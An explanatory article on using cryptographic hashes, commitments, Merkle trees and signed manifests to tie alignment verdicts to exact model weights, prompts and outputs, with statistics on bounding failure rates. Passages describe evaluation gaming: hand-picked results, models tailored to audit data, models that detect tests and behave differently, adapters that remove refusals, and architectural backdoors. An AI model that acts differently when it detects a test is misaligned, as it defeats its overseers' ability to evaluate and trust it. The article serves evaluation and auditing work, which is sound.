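# Using cryptographic hashes to tie alignment judgements to exact model weights, prompts and outputs

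## Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any digital content, from a sentence to the files of a large AI model, into a short, fixed-length value called a digest, which changes when the content changes. Programmers use digests to check downloads, sign documents and detect altered files. Digests could also tie a judgement about an AI model's alignment (whether it behaves as the people responsible for it intend) to exactly what a reviewer examined. Hash functions, digital signatures and public logs are mature tools, but their use for judgements about how models behave is still mostly limited to proposals and prototypes.

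A model's product name does not identify the exact weights, prompts or software behind it. Suppose a reviewer examines "Model 4.5" in March and approves it. By April the provider may have trained the model further, rewritten the instructions that precede every conversation or replaced the software that runs it, all under the same name, and a user who asks for "Model 4.5" cannot tell. Tinfoil (2026), a company that rents out AI models on secured hardware, says a provider might serve the published model, a quantised copy (one with its numbers stored at lower precision to save memory and cost) without telling customers, or a version that accepts less text when traffic is heavy. Tinfoil sells a remedy, so its account is poor evidence of how often this happens, but even an honest provider can change a model without changing its name.

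### Hash functions

SHA-256 is among the most widely used hash functions. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the algorithm and allows any input shorter than 2^64 bits, about 2.3 million terabytes. The output is always 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The algorithm pads the input, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in turn into a state of eight 32-bit words, using 64 mixing steps per block. The state after the last block is the digest. The algorithm uses no secret key or randomness, so anyone who hashes the same bytes gets the same digest.

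In the usual text encoding, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 digests begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03 in hexadecimal. On average, changing one bit of the input flips about half of the output bits. A reviewer comparing model digests can therefore see only whether they match. A model with one altered weight and an entirely different model would both fail to match the original, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the digests which was the close copy.

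There are far more possible inputs than digests, so different inputs with equal digests must exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. NIST's *Hash Functions* separates three versions of that search:

| Property | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker must find | Rough work for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | A randomly chosen digest | An input that has this digest | 2^256 |
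| Second-preimage resistance | One particular input | A different input with the same digest | 2^256, less for long inputs |
| Collision resistance | Nothing | Any two different inputs with the same digest | 2^128 |

Collisions take less work to find because the attacker can use any two inputs whose digests match. A collection of n digests contains about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so a match becomes likely once n is somewhere near 2^128. That is still out of reach, since a machine computing 10^21 digests a second would need about eleven billion years. Second preimages take less work to find for longer inputs, because a long input passes through many intermediate states and an attacker can aim at any of them. NIST accounts for this by subtracting log2(length/512) from the exponent, with the length in bits. A single 140-gigabyte file has about 2^31 blocks, which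 leaves 2^225, also out of reach.

The hash property that matters depends on who might cheat. An outsider who wants to swap a reviewed model for a malicious one must find a malicious file with the same digest as the reviewed file, which is a second-preimage search. A dishonest developer has an easier task. Before the review, they can prepare many variants of a harmless model and many of a harmful one, look for a pair with the same digest, submit the harmless one and deploy the other. Variants are easy to make, since choosing whether to flip the lowest-order bit in each of 128 weights gives 2^128 files that behave almost alike. When the content's author might cheat, as a developer under review might, the protection is therefore collision resistance, which for a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 hash computations to break, rather than the 2^256 needed to find a second preimage.

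SHA-1, an older function, failed on this property. NIST dates the serious attack on its collision resistance to 2005 and plans to complete the move away from it by the end of 2030. The full 64-step SHA-256 has not been broken so far, so cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes a collision found in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical attacks to 35 steps. A follow-up preprint from June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presents a theoretical attack on 38 steps with a complexity of 2^104.3, but reports no effective attack on 39-step SHA-256.

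That leaves a wide margin, but not a permanent one, and AI systems now help find attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The finding affects no system in production and does not concern SHA-256. Still, a record meant to last for years should name its hash function, so that its keepers can rehash the same content with a newer function before the old one fails.

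### Merkle trees

One digest over a whole file has a practical drawback: checking any part of the file means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the digests together in pairs. Take four blocks, B1 to B4, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, give the following rules:

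```
L1 = H(0x00 ‖ B1)    L2 = H(0x00 ‖ B2)
L3 = H(0x00 ‖ B3)    L4 = H(0x00 ‖ B4)

N12 = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

R = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
```

R is the root. A change to any block changes its leaf digest, the digest above that, and R. Someone who knows only R can check that B3 belongs to the file if they are given B3, L4 and N12, without seeing B1, B2 or B4. They compute L3 from B3, N34 from L3 and L4, and a root from N12 and N34, then compare that root with R.

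The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent an attack that produces a second preimage without any search. Without them, an attacker could present the 64 bytes L1 ‖ L2 as a block of data. The digest of that block would be N12, so a two-block file made of L1 ‖ L2 and L3 ‖ L4 would have the same root as the original four-block file.

The saving grows with the size of the data. Tinfoil's example is a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, cut into 4-kilobyte blocks, which gives about 34 million blocks under one 32-byte root. In a binary tree, the path from any block to the root has at most 26 steps, so checking one block takes at most 26 digests, or 832 bytes. Tinfoil's own tree gives each node 128 children instead of two, which shortens the path to four levels. Storing this tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files.

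According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, Linux can already build a Merkle tree over a file, make the file read-only and check every later read against the tree, so that reads of corrupted data fail. The tree's root hash depends on block size and tree shape as well as content, so two people comparing roots need to agree on both.

Hashing a large model takes few resources compared with training or even storing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings on a machine with 128 virtual processors, using a flatter scheme that hashes a file in one-gigabyte chunks and then hashes the list of results. Gemma-2b, at 14 gigabytes, took 0.9 seconds. Llama-3.1-70B, at 263 gigabytes, took 167 seconds, and Llama-3.1-405B, whose repository holds about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. The time rises steeply once the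 files no longer fit in memory and disk speed becomes the limit.

### Commitments

A digest does not reliably hide its input. If a reviewer publishes the digest of a verdict that can only be "safe" or "unsafe", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The same goes for a short prompt, or any text an outsider can guess.

A commitment repairs this with a random value. To commit to a message m, one draws a random string r of, say, 256 bits, keeps it secret and publishes

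C = H(r ‖ m).

To open the commitment, the committer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute C. The scheme should be hiding and binding. Hiding means that C gives an observer no usable information about m. The observer cannot test a guess at m without also guessing r. Binding means that the committer cannot open C to a different message. When r has a fixed length, binding follows from collision resistance, because two different openings of C would be two different inputs with the same digest. Hiding requires somewhat more than preimage resistance, since a function could be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. Cryptographers usually argue for hiding by treating H as a random function.

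An evaluator could commit to a set of secret test questions before a developer submits a model, and open the commitment after the test. The commitment hides the questions from the developer before the test and prevents the evaluator from changing them after seeing the answers. The evaluator needs to keep the random value used in the commitment safe, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

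Engineers often use "commitment" more loosely. Tinfoil, for example, calls the root hash of a model a commitment even though the model is public. This usage can mislead readers into thinking that private content is hidden. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the standard ways of committing to a set and proving that an item is in it do not typically hide the other items. In a plain Merkle tree, the proof for B3 discloses L4, so anyone who can guess B4 can check the guess against L4. Adding a fresh random value to each block before hashing it prevents this.

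### Signatures and transparency logs

A digest alone doesn't show who approved a model, because anyone can compute the digest and write "approved" beside it. A digital signature identifies the signer. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. A signing algorithm combines the private key with a digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that digest. Producing a signature that passes this check is infeasible without the private key. Because the algorithm signs the digest rather than the full content, if two inputs collide (have the same digest), a signature on one is equally valid for the other. NIST therefore calls collision resistance a necessary property for signatures.

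Someone must also vouch that the public key belongs to the person or organisation named as its owner. Companies called certificate authorities do this for websites, but in 2011 an attacker broke into one of them, DigiNotar. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that the break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates.

Even when the keys are secure, a signer can put any date on a statement. The signer can also sign two contradictory statements, such as one verdict for the regulator and another for customers, and show each audience only its own. A transparency log addresses both problems. It is a public list that its operator can only extend, built as a Merkle tree with the entries as leaves. Anyone who submits a signed statement gets back a signed timestamp from the log. Later, anyone can request an inclusion proof, which is the same kind of short path of digests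 that tied B3 to R.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held four entries with root R, an observer saved R, and the log has since grown to seven. If S is the root over the three new entries, the new root is H(0x01 ‖ R ‖ S). The operator supplies S, and the observer combines it with the saved R and checks the result against the new root. If anyone had altered, removed or backdated one of the first four entries, the two would not match. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof for a log of n entries needs at most about log2(n) + 1 digests, or 31 for a billion entries. Observers can therefore check the order of the entries, but they must still trust the operator for the clock time in each timestamp.

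A log does not stop anyone from entering a forged certificate. It helps only if the website's owner checks the log and finds the forgery. The same would hold for verdicts on AI models, and an unfavourable verdict that nobody submits would leave no trace. The log also cannot by itself guarantee that everyone sees the same entries, because a dishonest operator could show different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Observers can reduce the risk by comparing the signed roots they have received from a log, because two different roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct.

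### The parts of a model call

Any file or text can go through these tools, so the remaining task is to list what there is to hash when someone uses a language model. One call involves the following:

- The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed. They make up nearly all of the model's bulk.
- The tokeniser is a much smaller component that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each a number, and turns numbers back into text.
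- The system prompt is text that the company offering the service places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may set a role, rules or a tone.
- The user input is whatever the user sends, including earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents.
- The sampling settings govern how the software picks each next token.
- The output is the text that results.

The software uses the tokeniser to convert the system prompt and user input into numbers, then computes a score z_i for every token in the vocabulary from those numbers and the weights. It converts the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature setting. A lower T concentrates more of the probability on the top-scoring token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it reaches a stopping point. Other settings may exclude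 unlikely tokens, cap the length or fix the seed of the random number generator.

Because models sample their outputs at random, the same weights and input can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. To judge something definite, a reviewer therefore has to judge an act, which is one run of a model, identified by its weights, software, settings, full input and output. An act record lists the digests and settings that identify the act, and a verdict is the reviewer's signed judgement on one or more acts. If the record omits the system prompt, it matches every act that differs only in the system prompt, though the reviewer may have seen only one of them.

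An act record is also only a claim, because anyone can write the digest of a real model's weights next to the digest of an invented output and sign the pair. Hashing alone cannot show whether the model produced the output. That requires a rerun of the model, a report from secured hardware (a trusted execution environment), or a mathematical proof of the computation, possibly a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the weights secret.

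## Judging an act and judging a model

Suppose a reviewer has the record of one act. A model with known weights received a request to write a threatening letter and refused, and the reviewer signs a verdict that the refusal was acceptable. Readers could take any of four claims from work of this kind, each stronger than the one before:

1. This act was acceptable.
2. Every act in this list was acceptable.
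3. These weights act acceptably on inputs of this kind.
4. This model is aligned.

The first two claims concern finished events. A reviewer can read everything they cover, so they can be wrong only if the record is false or the reviewer judged badly. The third claim covers acts the model has not yet performed. The fourth covers every kind of input, and people who make it often also mean something about the model's inner workings. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats alignment as a hidden property that determines how a system would behave in every possible interaction, while any test observes only a finite number of them.

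How much one bad act matters depends on how the reviewer words the third claim. If the claim is that the weights never act unacceptably on such inputs, a single bad act refutes it, and good acts can never establish it, because the next input may be the exception. If the claim is that the weights fail at most once in a hundred times, one bad act doesn't refute it and may even support it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%, for a model tested on 520 prompts. At 1% the tester should expect about five failures, so exactly one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

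Whether one bad act refutes the fourth claim depends on what "aligned" means. A model that misreads an ambiguous request has acted badly, but few people would call it misaligned for that alone. A reviewer who signs the fourth claim should therefore state how many failures, and of what kind, would make it false.

### The argument for hashing

The argument for attaching a verdict to digests, and not to a product name, has three premises:

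1. Only what the reviewer examined can support the reviewer's judgement.
2. A product name can refer to different things on different days.
3. A digest refers to the same content everywhere.

It follows that a judgement attached to digests keeps its object, while a judgement attached to a name may lose it.

The first premise matches practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where developers write safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case must specify the system and the conditions under which the argument is valid. Their illustrative case for an AI model lists the model's size and training, who can use it and how the developer monitors that use. It also allows for later improvements up to a stated margin, beyond which the developer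 must write a new case.

That margin shows that the premise is too strong if "examined" means "tested". Reviewers can reasonably extend a judgement a little beyond their tests, as long as they state the assumption that lets them do so, and they also use other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to arguments that a model is safe because its developer found no fault in it before release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the safety argument. A record of acts contains none of those decisions. A reviewer who relies on them can also hash the design documents and training logs, though a log's digest does not show that the log is true. The premise holds in the weaker form that a judgement rests on what the reviewer examined and on assumptions that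 the reviewer should write down.

The second premise is the easiest to document. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matches the one the provider offers to the public. One model can also have several names. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results on 5,816 models, and had to match names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before they could compare results. This matching involves some guesswork, since an undated name may have pointed to a different version on the day of the test. A dated name is more precise, but readers still depend on the provider to keep the same weights behind it.

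Knowing the model would not be enough to identify the act either. Reuel and colleagues sorted the results by model, benchmark and type of score, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature.

The third premise is true as long as nobody can find collisions and everyone applies the same hash function to the same bytes. But a digest of the weights does not identify the rest of the act. Two files that hold the same numbers in different formats have different digests, so a mismatch does not prove that the model changed in any way that matters. If the developer deletes the weights, the verdict still refers to them, but nobody can examine them again.

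With those qualifications, attaching a verdict to digests identifies exactly which weights, prompts and outputs were judged, whether or not the verdict is correct. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) documents a test whose design created false verdicts and later removed them, while the model stayed the same. Hashing would have preserved those false verdicts unchanged. The argument also doesn't show that someone who types a question today reaches the weights the reviewer judged.

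### From single acts to a failure rate

A sceptic could accept all of this and still find approval of a single past act useless, because a user wants to know how the model will behave in the next conversation, which no reviewer has seen.

A model's past acts are evidence about its future ones when the same weights produce both. A human employee learns, tires and has second thoughts between tasks, but fixed weights stay the same. If a reviewer draws inputs at random from some population, each act is therefore a random sample from a distribution that doesn't change between draws.

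Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn input. The probability that n independent acts all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 500 this gives about 0.6%. A quick approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. By that calculation, a service that handles a million conversations could have up to about 6,000 failures and still be consistent with the 500 clean acts.

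*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and gives the number of clean trials needed for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The table adds three other lengths.

| Clean, independent acts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | about 98,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
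| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.6% or more, a run of 500 acts without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be 0.1%, and a model with that rate would get through 500 acts without a failure about 61% of the time. If the reviewer found one failure among the 500, the upper bound would rise to about 0.95%.

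Published test suites are too short to provide much evidence about rare harms. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a run without a failure puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate at best. Kaur calculates that for any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur does not claim to know whether models help with chemical or biological weapons that rarely. If they do, a developer needs another kind of evidence to show that a model won't give such help.

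A skilled attacker can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a campaign of attacks would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, that single result is as strong evidence of safety as a clean run of roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and a real tester would have to measure the campaign's success rate on a model known to be unsafe. Because the attacker writes each message in light of the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, and recording a hundred such messages as a hundred independent acts would overstate the evidence.

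Ordinary test prompts are often not independent either. A tester may write ten variations of one prompt, and a model that handles the first properly will probably handle the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 500 acts carry about as much information as 263 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

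The reviewer must also state what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card (a published description of a model and its tests) for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in total, and reported that four of the prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It did not report how many of the responses were bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience. They could have calculated it from a list of 1,640 act records with a verdict on each.

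The definition of failure also matters. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports incoherent output in 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses and almost none of Gemma's, but Gemma failed to refuse much more often, in 14.1% of responses. The apparent gap between the two models therefore depends on whether incoherence counts as a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines developers' own reports, says more generally that a count needs a stated sampling rule, target behaviour and criterion for an error. A 0% reported without a denominator may not be an exact zero.

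The phrase "inputs of this kind" in the third claim needs the same care, because a clean run bounds the failure rate only for the population the reviewer sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The two sets may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

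### Hand-picked acts

These calculations all assume that the reviewer sees every act in the sample. Suppose instead that the developer supplies the records. A model that fails 5% of the time produces about 9,500 good acts in 10,000 runs. The developer can pick 500 of them, sign each record and enter them in a transparency log. Every digest and signature would check out, but the true failure rate would be more than eight times the calculated bound.

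Developers can also run a whole test several times and report only the best result. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 acts without a failure. If its developer runs the test 27 times with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 16%.

The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard let some providers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Choosing among variants is not quite the same as repeating a test on one model, because one variant may truly be better than the others, but luck inflates the winning score in both cases. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every submitted result, with no option to retract it.

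An evaluator can apply the same idea to acts. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes a commitment to the list of prompts, the number of runs per prompt, the settings and the definition of failure, and then logs each run as it happens, including crashes and retries. After the test, the evaluator opens the commitment, and anyone can check that the log contains the right number of acts for every prompt. If the evaluator committed to 500 acts and the log holds 480, a cautious reader can count the missing 20 as failures. An evaluator who starts five tests and abandons four would leave five commitments in the log.

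Parts of this are already in use. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, publishes a SHA-256 digest that fixes the parameters of its 1,200 hidden test items, and further digests that fix their wording and the grading software. The benchmark generates the items from a secret 32-byte key, so if they leak, the maintainers can generate a new set from a new key. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* links its results to rules set in advance. The log of each run records the exact version of the test code and whether anyone had changed it since, and a published manifest lists the digests of the logs. The researchers plan to add independent timestamps in their third series of tests.

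Even so, a developer who already has the prompts can test the model on them privately, leave those runs out of the log, and request the official test only when the model is ready.

### Tests the provider knows in advance

A provider who knows the test can prepare a model for it, and the cryptography will not detect this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) demonstrates the problem in certification schemes where a provider commits to a secret model and gives an auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes a test. Under the paper's attack, a committed model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but score under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The commitment and the proof were still valid, but the proof covered only the model's performance on the audit data.

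Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly exposed to the attack. Three were fully vulnerable. The other three are described in too little detail for a firm verdict, but their descriptions suggest running audits on public datasets, which a provider could know beforehand. Even the three schemes that resisted the attack give guarantees only for the data they check.

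Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, on tables of data such as census and credit records. They measured accuracy and fairness, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. The experiments therefore do not show how large a gap a provider could create in a large language model, but the reasoning behind them does not depend on the type of model.

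The paper distinguishes a property on the audit set from a property on the distribution. Write h for the model and S for the audit set. Then f(h, S) = 1 means that h passes on S, for example by making few enough errors. F(h) = 1 means that h would be likely enough to pass on a new set S′ from the same distribution D:

F(h) = 1 exactly when Pr[f(h, S′) = 1] > q, with S′ drawn at random from D,

where q is a chosen threshold. The schemes prove f, but the auditor wants to know F. In terms of the four claims, f corresponds to the second, about every act in a list, and F to the third, about inputs of a kind.

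Inferring F from f uses the same statistical reasoning as the 500 acts, and that reasoning requires S to be independent of h. The formula (1 − p)^n holds for a fixed model and randomly drawn inputs. If the provider chooses h after seeing S, it can guarantee a clean run even when p is large, so a clean run gives no bound on p.

The model therefore has to be fixed before anyone draws the tests. Luck and colleagues build their remedy on this order:

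1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model.
2. The auditor draws test data at random from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves how the committed model performs on those data.

The provider cannot swap the model after the first step, because the commitment is binding. It also cannot tailor the model to test data that the auditor has not yet drawn. The provider may know D and train for it, but this is harmless because a model that does well on D in general has the property the auditor is looking for.

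An accuracy audit of this kind needs a fairly large sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues show that, with n samples, the chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the chance of rejecting a model that meets the target. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, each chance is below 0.001. The audit needs many more samples than the earlier calculation because its bound has to hold for any error rate, whereas the 0.6% bound applies only when the reviewer finds no failures.

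The evaluator can draw the tests late and still prevent hand-picking by fixing the prompts after the provider has committed to the model but before the first run. A secret list made before the provider's commitment would also work, but readers would have to trust that it stayed secret. Another option is to use a key like the one in *MedPhysBench*. The evaluator commits to a secret key, the provider commits to the model, and software generates the prompts from the key and the provider's commitment together. Neither side can then steer the choice of prompts unless the two collude.

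For a language model, the provider's commitment should also cover the system prompt, which the provider could otherwise rewrite after seeing the tests.

With this order, the provider usually sees the test data during the audit, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them for that provider's next model. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data regularly, using further cryptography to hide the data even during the audit, or auditing continuously on users' data after release.

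### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks the sampling assumption too, even if the auditor draws the prompts after the provider commits. The prompts are new to the model, but they may share features that real requests lack. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most capable language models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

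Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model said too often that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions the same case, but also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks made little difference to what models did.

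Santos-Grueiro shows that the problem can arise from ordinary training. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the signs were only implicit. He also proves that, when models can pick up such signs, no analysis of test results can distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one that would produce the same results under the same testing procedure. Good behaviour in tests is therefore necessary for the fourth claim but cannot establish it, and Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators would also need information from inside the model.

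For the third claim, an auditor could sample from real use. The provider would commit to a record of every conversation as it takes place, and the auditor would later pick some at random to review. Neither the provider nor the model could predict which conversations the auditor would pick, and the sample would reflect how people actually use the model. But any failures in the sample would already have reached users.

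## Identifying the model

An audit in which the provider first commits to a model works only if both sides agree on what the model consists of. Engineers often use "hashing a model" to mean hashing its weight files. These files are only tables of numbers, and other files and software determine how those numbers are used. If a record contains only the digest of the weights, a provider can change the model's behaviour considerably and still match the record.

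### What to hash besides the weights

The architecture is the series of calculations that the software performs with the weights, and a small configuration file usually describes it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, parallel calculations that draw information from earlier tokens. A weight matrix with 4,096 columns can serve 32 heads of 128 columns each or 16 heads of 256. The same weight file would load without an error under either setting, but the outputs would differ. A small change to the setting that controls how the model encodes word positions would be harder to notice, because it mostly affects long conversations. In its announcement of a library for signing models, Google also warns of architectural backdoors, which are changes to the calculation that add new behaviour only on specific inputs.

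The tokeniser takes the number for each token from a vocabulary file. If someone swaps the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" in that file, a model that picks the original number for "unsafe" will print "safe", even though its weights haven't changed.

A chat template is a short program that joins the system prompt and the turns of a conversation into one text, with markers showing who wrote each part. A model is trained with particular markers and may follow instructions less reliably if the template uses others. The template can also add its own text, such as a default system prompt. Because it is a program, it can add text only when, for example, the user mentions a certain company.

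An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model while leaving the original files alone. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, the software replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + sBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, against 16.8 million in W. Developers use adapters to teach a model a task or a style, but the same method can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. A record should list every active adapter, with its digest and its scaling factor, since changing s alone changes the behaviour.

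The inference code loads all these files, runs the calculation and returns the text. It can forbid certain tokens, add a fixed vector to the model's intermediate results to shift its tone, or filter the output, and bugs can also alter the output. A record therefore needs a digest of the whole software package, including its libraries.

The inference code also sets the numerical precision. A provider can keep 16-bit weights on disk and round them to 4 bits while loading, so the files match their digests even though the model runs on different weights. The precision of the arithmetic also matters, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In the common 16-bit format, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, since the format cannot represent 2,049, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute slightly different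 token scores, and may pick different tokens when the top two are nearly tied. A record should state the precision of the weights and of the arithmetic, and preferably the type of processor.

### Signing a manifest

Software engineers already have a method for treating a model's files as one unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Its central part is a manifest, a list of the model's files with the digest of each. The manifest for a small model might look like this, with D1 to D5 standing for digests:

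```
chat_template.jinja        D1
config.json                D2
model-00001.safetensors    D3
model-00002.safetensors    D4
tokenizer.json             D5
```

Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher hashes each file. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the signing library's hashing functions, gives SHA-256 as the default. The library can also list the pieces of a large file separately, which is faster but makes the manifest longer.
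2. The software assembles the manifest and puts it into canonical form, one agreed way of writing it as bytes. Without this step, two people could list the same five files in a different order and get different digests for the same model. Hashing the canonical manifest then gives one root digest for the whole model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. A transparency log records the signature.
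5. The user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each digest with the manifest.

Step 3 normally requires a private key, and anyone who steals it can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reduces this risk with certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher first proves its identity through an existing account. A certificate authority then issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The log stores the signature with the certificate and shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired, so users can still verify the model later. Publishers can also use ordinary keys or company certificates instead.

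The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because otherwise a model with a valid signature from an unknown person would pass. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as valid only if every component matches the manifest. But it allows users to check just the components they need, for example when a model hub (a website that distributes models) offers the same model in several file formats.

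The manifest covers only the files that the publisher included. Sigstore's library leaves out Git's version-control files and lets the publisher exclude others, such as a README. This option is meant for files that do not affect behaviour, but the publisher decides which files those are. If the publisher and the user both exclude the chat template, anyone can rewrite the template later and the signature will still verify. A reviewer should therefore read the list of files before signing a verdict on the root digest. The inference code, the active adapters and the precision settings are often stored outside the model's folder, so the act record has to identify them separately.

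### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the named identity signed the manifest and that the files have not changed since. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also advises users to check the files after downloading them and again just before loading them.

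Even the proof of origin depends on who controls the account. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) discusses registries that sign whatever packages their users upload. Such a signature protects against an altered copy on another server, but a release uploaded with stolen credentials gets the same signature as a genuine one. The same applies to a model hub that signs uploads automatically.

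A publisher can sign two versions of a model, log both and send each to a different customer, so Google's claim that the public log guarantees every user gets the exact same model is too strong.

A signature on a model's files is no evidence that the model is good. CoSAI states that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and the same is true of alignment. If a developer trains a deceptive model and signs it, the signature will still verify.

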